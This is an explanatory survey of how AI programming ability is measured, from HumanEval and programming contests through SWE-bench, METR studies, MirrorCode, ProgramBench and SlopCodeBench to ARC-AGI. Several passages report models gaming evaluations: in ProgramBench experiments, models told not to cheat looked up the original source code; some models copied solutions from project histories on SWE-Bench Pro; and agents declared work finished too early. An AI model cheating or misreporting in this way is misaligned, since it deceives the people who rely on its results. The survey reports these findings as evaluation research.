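The score for 100 attempts overstates how useful the model would be in practice, because someone still has to identify a correct attempt. The hidden tests do this during the experiment, but a programmer who asks for a new function usually has no tests for it yet. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with an improved version of Codex. Given 100 attempts per problem, it wrote at least one correct function for 77.5 percent of the problems. When they picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it was correct for only 44.5 percent of the problems.

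Codex had particular trouble with descriptions that combined several simple steps, such as converting text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each extra step cut its success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can program two such steps can program ten. Codex had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, far more than a programmer sees in a career, yet Chen and colleagues expected a strong student to solve more of the problems than Codex after one introductory course.

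These weaknesses didn't last long. The best HumanEval score in a table in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) was 69.5 percent with one attempt. Leading models passed 90 percent the following year, and by then the test could no longer distinguish between them. HumanEval had shown that models could turn a clear description into a few lines of working code, but most of its problems require little more.

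### Programming contests

Contest problems are harder because the description doesn't suggest how to write the program. Contestants get several problems and a few hours. A server runs their programs on hidden tests, which include unusual inputs and inputs so large that a slow method runs out of time.

In a medium-difficulty problem called Backspace, you type a given text one letter at a time, but you may press Backspace instead of typing any letter. The program must determine whether you can end up with a second given text. For example, you can get "ba" from "ababa", but you can't get "bb". Trying every combination would take far too long, since the text can have 100,000 letters. A faster solution works backwards from the ends of both texts. If the last letters match, it keeps them and moves on. If they don't, it skips two letters of the first text, because pressing Backspace loses both the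 letter you would have typed and the one before it.

Li and colleagues trained DeepMind's AlphaCode on code from GitHub and then on past programming contest problems. For each new problem, it wrote many programs, ran them on the examples in the problem statement and threw out those that failed. It then grouped the remaining programs and submitted a small selection. In 10 simulated contests with more than 5,000 participants each, it ranked in the top 54.3 percent on average, just below the middle.

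Like Deep Blue, AlphaCode relied on a huge number of candidates, but it had to produce them from a description in English. Li and colleagues found that it didn't copy sections of code from its training data. A narrow method like Deep Blue's search wouldn't have been enough, because nobody can list all the possible programs and score each one.

Li and colleagues also found that in existing collections of contest problems, 30 to 60 percent of the programs that passed all the tests were wrong, because there were too few tests to catch their mistakes. They added more tests to their own collection, which reduced the figure to 4 percent. Earlier scores had therefore been too high, even though they were only about 1 to 5 percent.

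Models overtook nearly all human contestants within about three years. The International Collegiate Programming Contest is the leading contest for university students, and 139 teams reached its 2025 finals. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reported that a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems in the same five hours the students had, and would have ranked second. One of the 10, which no student team solved, was about opening and closing ducts to fill a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. A duct can be partly open, so there are infinitely many arrangements.

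OpenAI's system solved all 12 ICPC problems, one more than the best human team. It got 11 right on the first submission and the hardest one on the ninth. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), said the company hadn't trained any model specifically for the ICPC. The system could run its programs to check them but had no internet access.

In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat 12 of the world's best competitive programmers at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. It solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). It also won the division for open-ended problems, where an OpenAI model had come second the year before. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world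 coding competition* (2026) concluded that people would probably never again have a realistic chance of beating the top models in such a contest.

A month later, a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The best human scored 498.27. This system did have special training for contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) also shows how much the set-up around a model matters. On the previous year's problems, special training raised a smaller Nemotron model's score from 130 to 291. Letting it write many solutions, evaluate them and improve them raised the score to 468, above the mark for a gold medal.

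Lin and Cheng called Gemini's result a significant step toward AGI. They work for Google, but their claim has some support. The problems are new and take ingenuity to solve, and OpenAI's ICPC system relied mostly on general-purpose models, whereas the machine that won at chess could only play chess.

Contests remove the difficulty that made automatic programming look so hard, because a contest problem describes everything the program has to do, down to the largest possible input. The organisers have also prepared thorough tests, and nobody will need to read or change the program afterwards. AtCoder's algorithm problems take a lot of thought but are fairly easy to program once you have the idea. Contest results are therefore strong evidence that models can invent algorithms, but little evidence about whether a model can work out what a bank wants from its cash machines.

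### Repairing existing software: SWE-bench

Most programmers spend much of their time changing existing programs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a test built from real examples of this work, taken from 12 popular Python projects whose code is public on GitHub.

In one example, a user of Django, a toolkit for building websites, reported that it accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. In the original repair, a programmer replaced one symbol at the end of each of two patterns that describe a valid username. The programmer also had to submit the change to Django's maintainers, who checked it and merged it into the project.

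To turn a repair like this into a test question, the researchers restore the project to its state just before the repair. The model receives the bug report and the project's code, and writes a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. A program applies the patch and runs two kinds of hidden tests. Some, such as a test that tries a username with a line break at the end, fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone. Others already passed before the repair and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

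Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed changes. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported problem, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. This left 2,294 questions. The average project had 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. The average problem report had 195 words, and the average repair changed 33 lines.

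In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. The projects were far too large for its context window, so a word-matching formula called BM25 was used to pick files for it. In almost half of the cases, BM25 found none of the files that needed changing when limited to 27,000 tokens.

Finding the right place in the code wasn't the main difficulty, though. Claude 2 solved 4.8 percent of the problems when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human programmer had changed, and 5.9 percent when they also hid nearly everything except the lines around the change. In the original set-up, more than half of its patches couldn't be applied to the code, often because of simple inaccuracy rather than a lack of understanding.

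Scores rose quickly once better models could work as agents, searching through a project, running its code and correcting their own mistakes. Most developers reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 questions from the original test. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after experienced engineers had checked 1,699 of the original questions for fairness. The best score was 74.9 percent by about August 2025 and 80.9 percent by February 2026. These scores aren't strictly comparable with Claude 2's, because the selected questions are fairer, but that can explain only a small part of the rise.

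### What was wrong with the remaining questions

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI had engineers examine 138 programming questions that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of solving the problem. For example, one question asks for a change to how the code-checking tool Pylint draws diagrams, and the tests require a new function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the bug report. A programmer who solves the problem correctly but calls the function something else will fail.

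Other tests checked for things that weren't in the report. In one case, a programmer had repaired three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the tests checked all three, but the question described only one.

These faults put a rough limit on what a model could score without inside knowledge. About 82 of the 138 questions were flawed, or 16 percent of the full 500. If all of these were impossible without inside knowledge and the other questions were fair, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. The best model had already scored 80.9 percent, so the test had very little room left to measure improvement.

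OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 questions that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the question doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had probably added a setting with this name around version 4.1, so it was using information from its training about a later version of the software it was supposed to repair.

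OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to question three leading models and find out what they had memorized. Each reproduced details of some original repairs. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the number of the Django question about usernames, reproduced the bug report and the exact repair.

This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. Jimenez and colleagues had looked for the same problem in 2023 by comparing how well models did on repairs from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both, so memory doesn't seem to have helped them much at the time. But those models solved so few questions that the comparison was weak.

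### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and OpenAI found much less evidence that models had memorised them. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the questions were broken. An automatic check flagged 286 questions. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, which was that 200 were broken, or 27.4 percent of the full set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged question separately, and their review put the number at 249, or 34.1 percent.

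Many faults were the kinds OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests demanded details missing from the description. But the engineers judged that the tests for 9.4 percent of all the questions checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass.

The best model scored 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, so it must have passed at least a third of the 30 percent of questions found to be broken. Much of this may be because the tests were too easy to pass. Models may also have guessed what the tests required or found the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, which record every change.

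OpenAI's own models compete on these tests, so it has an interest in which ones people use. But its examples are easy to check because the projects are public. The faults can't explain why scores rose so fast, because the questions had the same faults at the start. Models must have become better at programming, at finding and guessing answers, or probably both.

Rich and Waters's point about descriptions also applies to these faults. People who work together on a project write bug reports for each other and can ask about anything unclear. The benchmark doesn't allow questions, and it treats the tests as a complete statement of what the writer wanted. Where a good programmer would ask, a model has to make an assumption, and it gets no credit for a sensible one that doesn't match the tests.

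### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

Even fair tests check only what a program does when it runs. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined what such tests miss. In its *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large public projects. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece of text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The projects' own programmers had taken 20 minutes to four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours.

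The agent's code passed the hidden tests 38 percent of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches closely, including four that had passed, and judged that the projects couldn't have used any of them without changes. All four that had passed lacked proper tests of their own, which these projects require. Three of the four had inadequate documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one didn't do its main job correctly, although it had passed every hidden test.

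METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed the tests, roughly a third of the time it took to do a task from scratch. These were rough guesses based on a few patches. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and a small company might accept code with poor documentation. METR used a simple agent and hadn't put much work into its instructions, so a better set-up might have avoided some of the faults.

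In a larger comparison, project maintainers decided which patches they would merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the share they would merge was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automatic tests.

This comparison had a human baseline, which is rare in tests of programming. The maintainers also judged the original human repairs, all of which had previously been merged, and would have merged only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the models' results by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 50 percent. The 24-point gap remains after this adjustment, so the maintainers' strictness alone doesn't explain it. METR also found, with less certainty, that the share of acceptable patches was rising more slowly than the test scores.

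### Do the tools make programmers faster?

A more practical way to judge a model's programming is to see whether programmers finish their work sooner with its help. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

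The 18 tasks in the August study came from the same experiment, and METR thinks they help explain the surprising slowdown. If a model produces code that works but isn't ready to use, someone has to read it, find what is missing and fix it. Programmers who know a project well may take longer to do that than to write the code themselves. But the experiment measured how people worked with the tools of early 2025, not how well a model can program alone, and it included only people who had little to gain from help navigating the code.

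METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. This time the results suggested a speed-up, but METR didn't trust the size of the effect, because many programmers withheld tasks they were no longer willing to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI would have saved the most time.

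## Building a large program from a description

The programming tests described so far require a model to write a few lines of code or change a program that other people designed. In 2022, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis drew up a list of tasks that includes reading novels and a much larger programming task. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or from talking to a non-expert user. He excluded programs made by combining existing libraries, which are collections of ready-made code.

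This is close to the old goal of automatic programming. Agents have now written programs much longer than 10,000 lines, so whether they meet the criterion depends on the rest of its wording.

### What the criterion asks for

Nobody can test directly whether a program is free of bugs. A tester can check the results for only some inputs, since even a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3 × 10^38. Tests also often miss part of the code. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) measured this for PHP, a language for building websites. The tests that PHP's developers wrote run only 65 percent of the lines in its interpreter, the program that runs PHP code, so they can't reveal bugs in the other 35 percent.

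In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and the proof can cover every input. But someone first has to write the specification in a formal language, which non-expert users are unlikely to manage. If the specification is wrong, the program will be wrong too. Verification also takes much more work than ordinary programming, so people have verified only a tiny fraction of software.

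Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* is a play-money prediction market on Marcus's criterion. Its creator thought "bug-free" was silly and untestable, so the market instead requires the AI's program to have no more bugs than a version that a person wrote. In July 2025, bettors gave this an 80 percent chance of happening by the end of 2029. The change makes sense because AGI means matching people, whose programs of this length usually have bugs too. But someone still has to decide whether ten small bugs are worse than one serious one, and the creator plans to rely on personal judgement.

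The creator also dropped the ban on libraries, asking whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines in assembly, a language very close to the machine's own instructions. Nearly all programmers use libraries, so the market's rules allow an AI to use them as much as people normally do. But the ban has a purpose, because a short program that calls a large library can do something impressive that the program's author would have no idea how to write.

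Ten thousand lines is a rough measure of size, since a program can be long because the job is big or because the code is repetitive. "Reliably" is even vaguer, because Marcus didn't say how often the AI has to succeed.

The hardest part is probably that the user isn't an expert. Someone describing Rich and Waters's cash machine wouldn't think to mention that the connection to the bank might fail, so the AI would have to ask about it or make a sensible assumption. Manifold's creator would accept a test that works like hiring a consultant, with follow-up questions and several submissions.

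### Why length matters

A long program is harder to get right than a short one, even if no part of it is especially difficult. Suppose a program of 10,000 lines has 100 parts of 100 lines each, and a model gets each part right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Then

P(all parts right) = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model that gets each part right with probability 0.9 would write a fully correct program about once in 38,000 attempts.

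This assumes that the model writes each part once and never returns to it. An agent can run tests and repair the errors they reveal. Let p be the chance that a part is right at first, and d the share of errors that the tests catch. If the agent repairs every error that the tests catch, without causing new ones, then a part is wrong at the end only if it was wrong at first and the tests missed the mistake. For n parts,

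P(all parts right) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))ⁿ

With p = 0.99 and tests that catch 90 percent of errors, the chance of a correct program rises from 37 to 90 percent. A model with p = 0.9 makes ten times as many errors but has the same chance if its tests catch 99 percent of them. Good tests can therefore make up for many programming errors. If the tests catch nothing, the chance for the model with p = 0.99 stays at 37 percent, however many times the agent runs them.

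In a real program, though, fixing one part can break another, and a bad decision about the overall structure can spoil many parts at once.

### Measuring length in hours

METR measures a job by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of job that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR tries the model on about 230 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. It then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as

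P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, a model with a time horizon of 12 hours will complete three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time.

According to METR (2026), a time horizon of 12 hours measures how much human work a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people.

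In January 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In February it put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Understanding AI pointed out that this was twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

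The interval was wide because METR was running out of tasks the model couldn't do. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, by a METR employee, reports that the collection had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had also guessed the human times for many of the long tasks instead of measuring them.

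The shape of the curve can also distort the estimates. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50 percent time horizon and lowers the 80 percent time horizon. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50 percent figure for recent models by up to 35 percent and raise the 80 percent figure by up to 100 percent. None of its tasks was longer than 30 hours. By August, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and its estimate for a model released in February was only a little below that.

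METR (2026) said that it had to add longer tasks. But a year-long task may not be harder than a month-long one in the way that a day-long task is harder than an hour-long one. Planned Obsolescence points out that you can't usefully split a one-hour repair among several people, because each step depends on the one before. You can split a month's work, and anything that takes years is nearly always a collection of smaller jobs. If every long project could be split this way, agents that could consistently do 80-hour jobs could work on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it.

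Planned Obsolescence doubts that this would fully work. People on a large project rely on a sense of the whole that their written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project well enough that nobody needs that sense might take two months.

### MirrorCode

In June 2026, Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode, a benchmark with much longer tasks. A model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include small utilities, tools for biologists and interpreters for programming languages.

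The model gets the program's documentation and some example tests, and can run the original program any number of times to see how it behaves. It has no internet access and can't use outside libraries. According to Epoch AI, the model's version counts as correct only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test. On average, 34 percent of the tests are hidden from the model, since it could otherwise pass by storing the right answers. Epoch AI scores the new program in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original, because the model could also cheat by writing a program that passes each request on to the original.

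In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, though no engineer was timed doing the work.

The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, which seems fair, but strictly speaking the attempt failed because the program isn't bug-free.

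Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its release with 56 percent, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. The 19-day run cost $2,600, and no person intervened. Few earlier benchmarks allowed a model to spend nearly that much.

The main caveat is contamination, because the original programs are open source and models have probably trained on their code. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed none, and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason the models succeeded, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

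### Work that is cheap to check

At 40 hours a week, Epoch AI's estimate for gotree is 80 to 680 hours. With Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours and b set to 1, the formula gives a 13 percent chance of completing an 80-hour job and less than 2 percent for a 680-hour one. Opus 4.7 is slightly newer, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, offers an explanation. It estimated that models' 50 percent time horizons were about 20 times longer on software jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. On such a job, an agent can write many tests, run them, fix whatever fails and continue for days. The tests reveal most of its bad decisions before they do much harm, so d in the calculation above is close to 1.

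Easy checking also helps during training, because a company can automatically reward a model for code that works. Redwood Research thinks it matters even more that the model can check its own work while doing it. Redwood expects models to do much worse on tasks that are easy for a company to mark but hard for the model to check for itself.

Redwood Research had AI agents attempt two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One of the resulting programs was close to beating a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The other looked likely to end up worse than the best free alternative. The code was low quality, and the agents often declared themselves finished too early.

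These are one organisation's private experiments, and it hasn't said what the projects were. It also expected models to manage only much shorter jobs when the work had to be reliable. It forecast that at the end of 2026 models would have a 50 percent time horizon of years or decades on jobs of this kind, but a 90 percent time horizon of only hours or days.

### A compiler and old video games

The best-known large program that agents have built is a compiler for C, a widely used programming language. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on it in parallel without internet access. They wrote about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system, which is millions of lines of C.

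Compilers are unusually easy to check. Programmers have collected large sets of test programs for them over decades, and you can also compile a big piece of software and see whether it works. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* recommends that kind of test because an error in one program usually causes visible problems in the software that depends on it.

Carlini also had an excellent existing compiler, GCC, to compare with. When the agents first tried to compile Linux, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If Linux worked, the bug wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled. This let each agent work on a different bug. Most projects don't have a finished version of the product to help find mistakes.

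The compiler had serious limitations. It relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. Later fixes and new features often broke things that already worked.

Hobbyists have used AI in a similar way to rebuild the source code of old video games. A finished game contains only machine instructions, without the names and structure that made the original code readable. The hobbyists try to write new source code that compiles to exactly the same instructions. This used to take teams of volunteers years.

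The work suits agents because a program can compare the result with the original. But it tests very little design skill, because the original game's designers already decided what the game should do and what a player would want.

### ProgramBench

Models did much worse on ProgramBench, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026. Its 200 tasks also involve rebuilding an existing program from its documentation and behaviour. The programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which converts video and sound. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, so more than half are shorter than Marcus asked for.

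None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tried rebuilt any program well enough to pass all its tests. The best was Opus 4.7, which had nearly rebuilt gotree. It passed at least 95 percent of the tests for 6 of the 200 programs (3 percent).

Part of the difference comes from the strict pass mark. The median program has 770 tests. If a model passed each one independently with probability 0.999, it would pass all 770 only 46 percent of the time. Errors in a real program tend to cluster, so the true odds are better, but a useful program can still fail.

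ProgramBench also doesn't show the model any of the tests, whereas a MirrorCode agent can run about two thirds of its benchmark's tests at any time. A ProgramBench agent has to decide what to try on the original program and then write its own tests.

The models also did surprisingly little work to rebuild programs that took people years. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps and six hours per program, but Opus 4.7 averaged only 93 model calls and $3.81, and GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls and 33 cents. This fits Redwood Research's complaint that agents declare themselves finished too early. A harness that made them continue might have raised the scores, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 475 calls and spent $27 per program and still did worse than Opus 4.7.

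The first complete success came within a week of the paper's date. Lieret (2026) announced on May 12 that GPT-5.5 had solved one of the tasks at two different effort settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. GPT-5.5 also did significantly better than Opus 4.7 on every measure. Scores for the later Claude Fable 5 are hard to interpret because its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100 percent on ProgramBench.

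Some people think the test is unfair. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that the test should mostly check behaviour that an agent could reasonably find, and give more weight to important features than to obscure ones. Yang and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. The agent can run the original program with any command that a hidden test uses, and they checked all 200 programs and found no tests that used options missing from the documentation.

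That shows the agent could have discovered the right behaviour, but not that a good programmer would have, because a program with dozens of options has far more combinations than anyone would try. Having professional programmers attempt the same jobs would help settle the question, but the paper doesn't report a human baseline.

To test how much models depend on remembered code, Yang and colleagues made them use a different programming language from that of the original program. The scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 fell noticeably, but the three GPT models' scores each rose by 4.2 percent, and the rest hardly changed. If the models had mostly been reproducing code from memory, all the scores would probably have fallen.

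In another experiment, four models had internet access but were told not to cheat. A panel of AI judges concluded that the three stronger models had cheated on 20 to 36 percent of the programs, mostly by looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of the programs, so these rates are rough. They are still a good reason to keep agents offline in such tests, because copying the original code is even easier than combining existing libraries.

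Yang and colleagues also looked at how the models organised their programs. The models tended to put everything in one file and write longer functions than people do, which matters to anyone who has to change the program later.

### When the requirements change

People rarely describe everything they want from a program at the start. They try it, notice what is missing and ask for more. SlopCodeBench tests this situation, giving the agent descriptions instead of an existing program to copy. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* lists 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent gets new requirements and has to extend its earlier program. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python code for text patterns. Later stages require the tool to recognise the structure of the code, make corrections automatically and handle other languages, including Java and Go.

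The agent sees a few examples but none of the tests, so it has to think of unusual cases itself. Under the strict rule, an agent solves a stage if it passes all the tests for that stage and for all earlier stages. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest strict score, solving 32 of the 196 stages (16.3 percent), or less than one stage per problem on average.

The strict rule is harsh because an agent that misses one unusual case at the start gets no credit for later work. A real user would report the bug, and the agent would probably fix it. When each stage counts separately, GPT-6 Astra solves 31.6 percent of stages. It passes the core tests, which cover a stage's main functions, 69.4 percent of the time. Most of its programs would therefore look fine in a demonstration but show faults later.

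Snorkel AI also measures how hard the code would be to maintain. One measure, called erosion, starts from a function's cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. Each function f has a mass:

mass(f) = complexity(f) × √(lines in f)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 9 lines with a complexity of 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the others have 6 each, so the erosion is 200/260, or 0.77. Anyone changing what this program does will probably have to understand the large function first.

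GPT-6 Astra's erosion was 0.56 at its highest effort setting and 0.70 at medium effort. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has no human scores to compare these with. Gabriel Orlanski, who leads the benchmark, and colleagues found that erosion increased during most runs on an earlier version. The agents kept adding to functions that were already complicated, when a good programmer would have stopped to reorganise them.

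Progress has also been slower here than on jobs that are easy to check. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a strict score of 9.2 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest programming models of late 2026, has 14.3 percent. The earlier calculation suggests one reason, which is that an agent without the tests has to guess which errors to look for and is likely to overlook the same cases in its own tests as in the program. Tests also don't catch problems with a program's structure.

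### How much of the criterion models have met

Models have met the length requirement. Gotree has 16,000 lines, and the C compiler has about ten times as many as Marcus asked for. They have also met the ban on gluing libraries together, in any ordinary sense, because MirrorCode blocks outside libraries and the compiler uses only its programming language's standard library. A strict judge could object that a model may have glued a program together from memory. Having models build programs that don't resemble anything public would answer that objection.

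Models haven't met the "bug-free" requirement if it is taken literally. Even the best version of gotree had a known fault, and the compiler had many. Whether models have met Manifold's version of the requirement is unknown, because nobody has paid programmers to build the same large programs from the same information and compared their bug counts with the models'. People might well do worse than one failure in 2,001 tests.

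How reliably AI can build a large program from a description depends on the kind of work. By mid-2026, a leading model succeeded a little more than half the time on large jobs with a precise specification and good tests. That is far from what Marcus's word "reliably" suggests, though later models probably do better. When requirements arrive in stages and the agent has to write its own tests, the best agents of late 2026 usually leave at least one mistake.

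Building a program of this length from a description in ordinary language is mostly untested. MirrorCode and ProgramBench give the agent a working program that shows the right output for any input, which is much better than a description. SlopCodeBench uses descriptions, but they are detailed and technical, with exact input and output formats. None of the three includes a non-expert user, whose first request would leave out most of what matters.

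Testing that part would require real users. The owner of a small business, for example, could describe the booking system she needs to an agent and, separately, to a hired programmer, and answer their questions. She would then use both systems for several months without knowing which was which, ask for changes as she thought of them, and record everything that went wrong. This would be slower and more expensive than running 770 automatic tests, which is probably why benchmarks have concentrated on programs that already exist.

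## Solving unfamiliar puzzles without instructions

It is often hard to tell how much of a model's score on a reading or programming test comes from material in its training data. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, a test in which every puzzle is meant to be new to whoever takes it. He started from a definition of intelligence and designed the puzzles to fit it, whereas most marker tasks began as somebody's hunch about what is hard for machines.

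### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a particular task shows little about intelligence, because a system's builders can produce as much skill as they want by adding training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. Deep Blue's designers did the learning themselves and put the results into the machine. Chollet thought that people who complain about the AI effect mistake the intelligence of the researchers who write a chess program for intelligence in the program.

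He concluded that no task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn new skills of many kinds. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over many tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knows from the start, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what that knowledge and practice prepared it for. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled, but the one that needed 10 rounds is more intelligent.

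Chollet's full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly in general, so ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. It gives test-takers very little experience of each puzzle and limits the useful priors to what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the idea that objects persist, simple counting and basic geometry. The puzzles contain no language. Chollet made 1,000 of them by hand and kept some private.

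### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns each input into its output. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and up to ten colours.

In a simple puzzle of this kind, the inputs are black grids with green lines on them. In one pair, the lines form a square box around four black cells. The output is the same except that those four cells are yellow, so the rule might be to fill in squares. In another pair, a crooked green line encloses an irregular region, which also turns yellow, so the shape doesn't matter. In the last pair, the box has a gap in its wall and the inside stays black. The rule must be to turn black cells yellow wherever green completely encloses them. The test-taker then gets a larger grid with several closed loops and a few that have gaps, and has to produce the whole output with every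 cell correct.

Any drawing program can fill an enclosed area. The hard part is working out from three examples that this puzzle requires it, when the next puzzle may be about symmetry or falling objects. Memorised answers don't help if every puzzle has its own rule, and three examples are far too few for the training that language models usually need.

### Five years of low scores

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first ARC-AGI competition, and the winner solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles. The winning program tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until it found one that turned every example input into the right output. This kind of search, which Deep Blue also used, remained the main approach for three years, and making language models larger hardly improved results.

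In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a competition and later a nonprofit that runs the test. At the time, ARC Prize described ARC-AGI as "the only AI eval which measures general intelligence". The record score rose from 34 percent at the launch to 53.5 percent by the end of that year's competition. The increase came from test-time training, in which a model trains a little further on a puzzle's own examples before answering.

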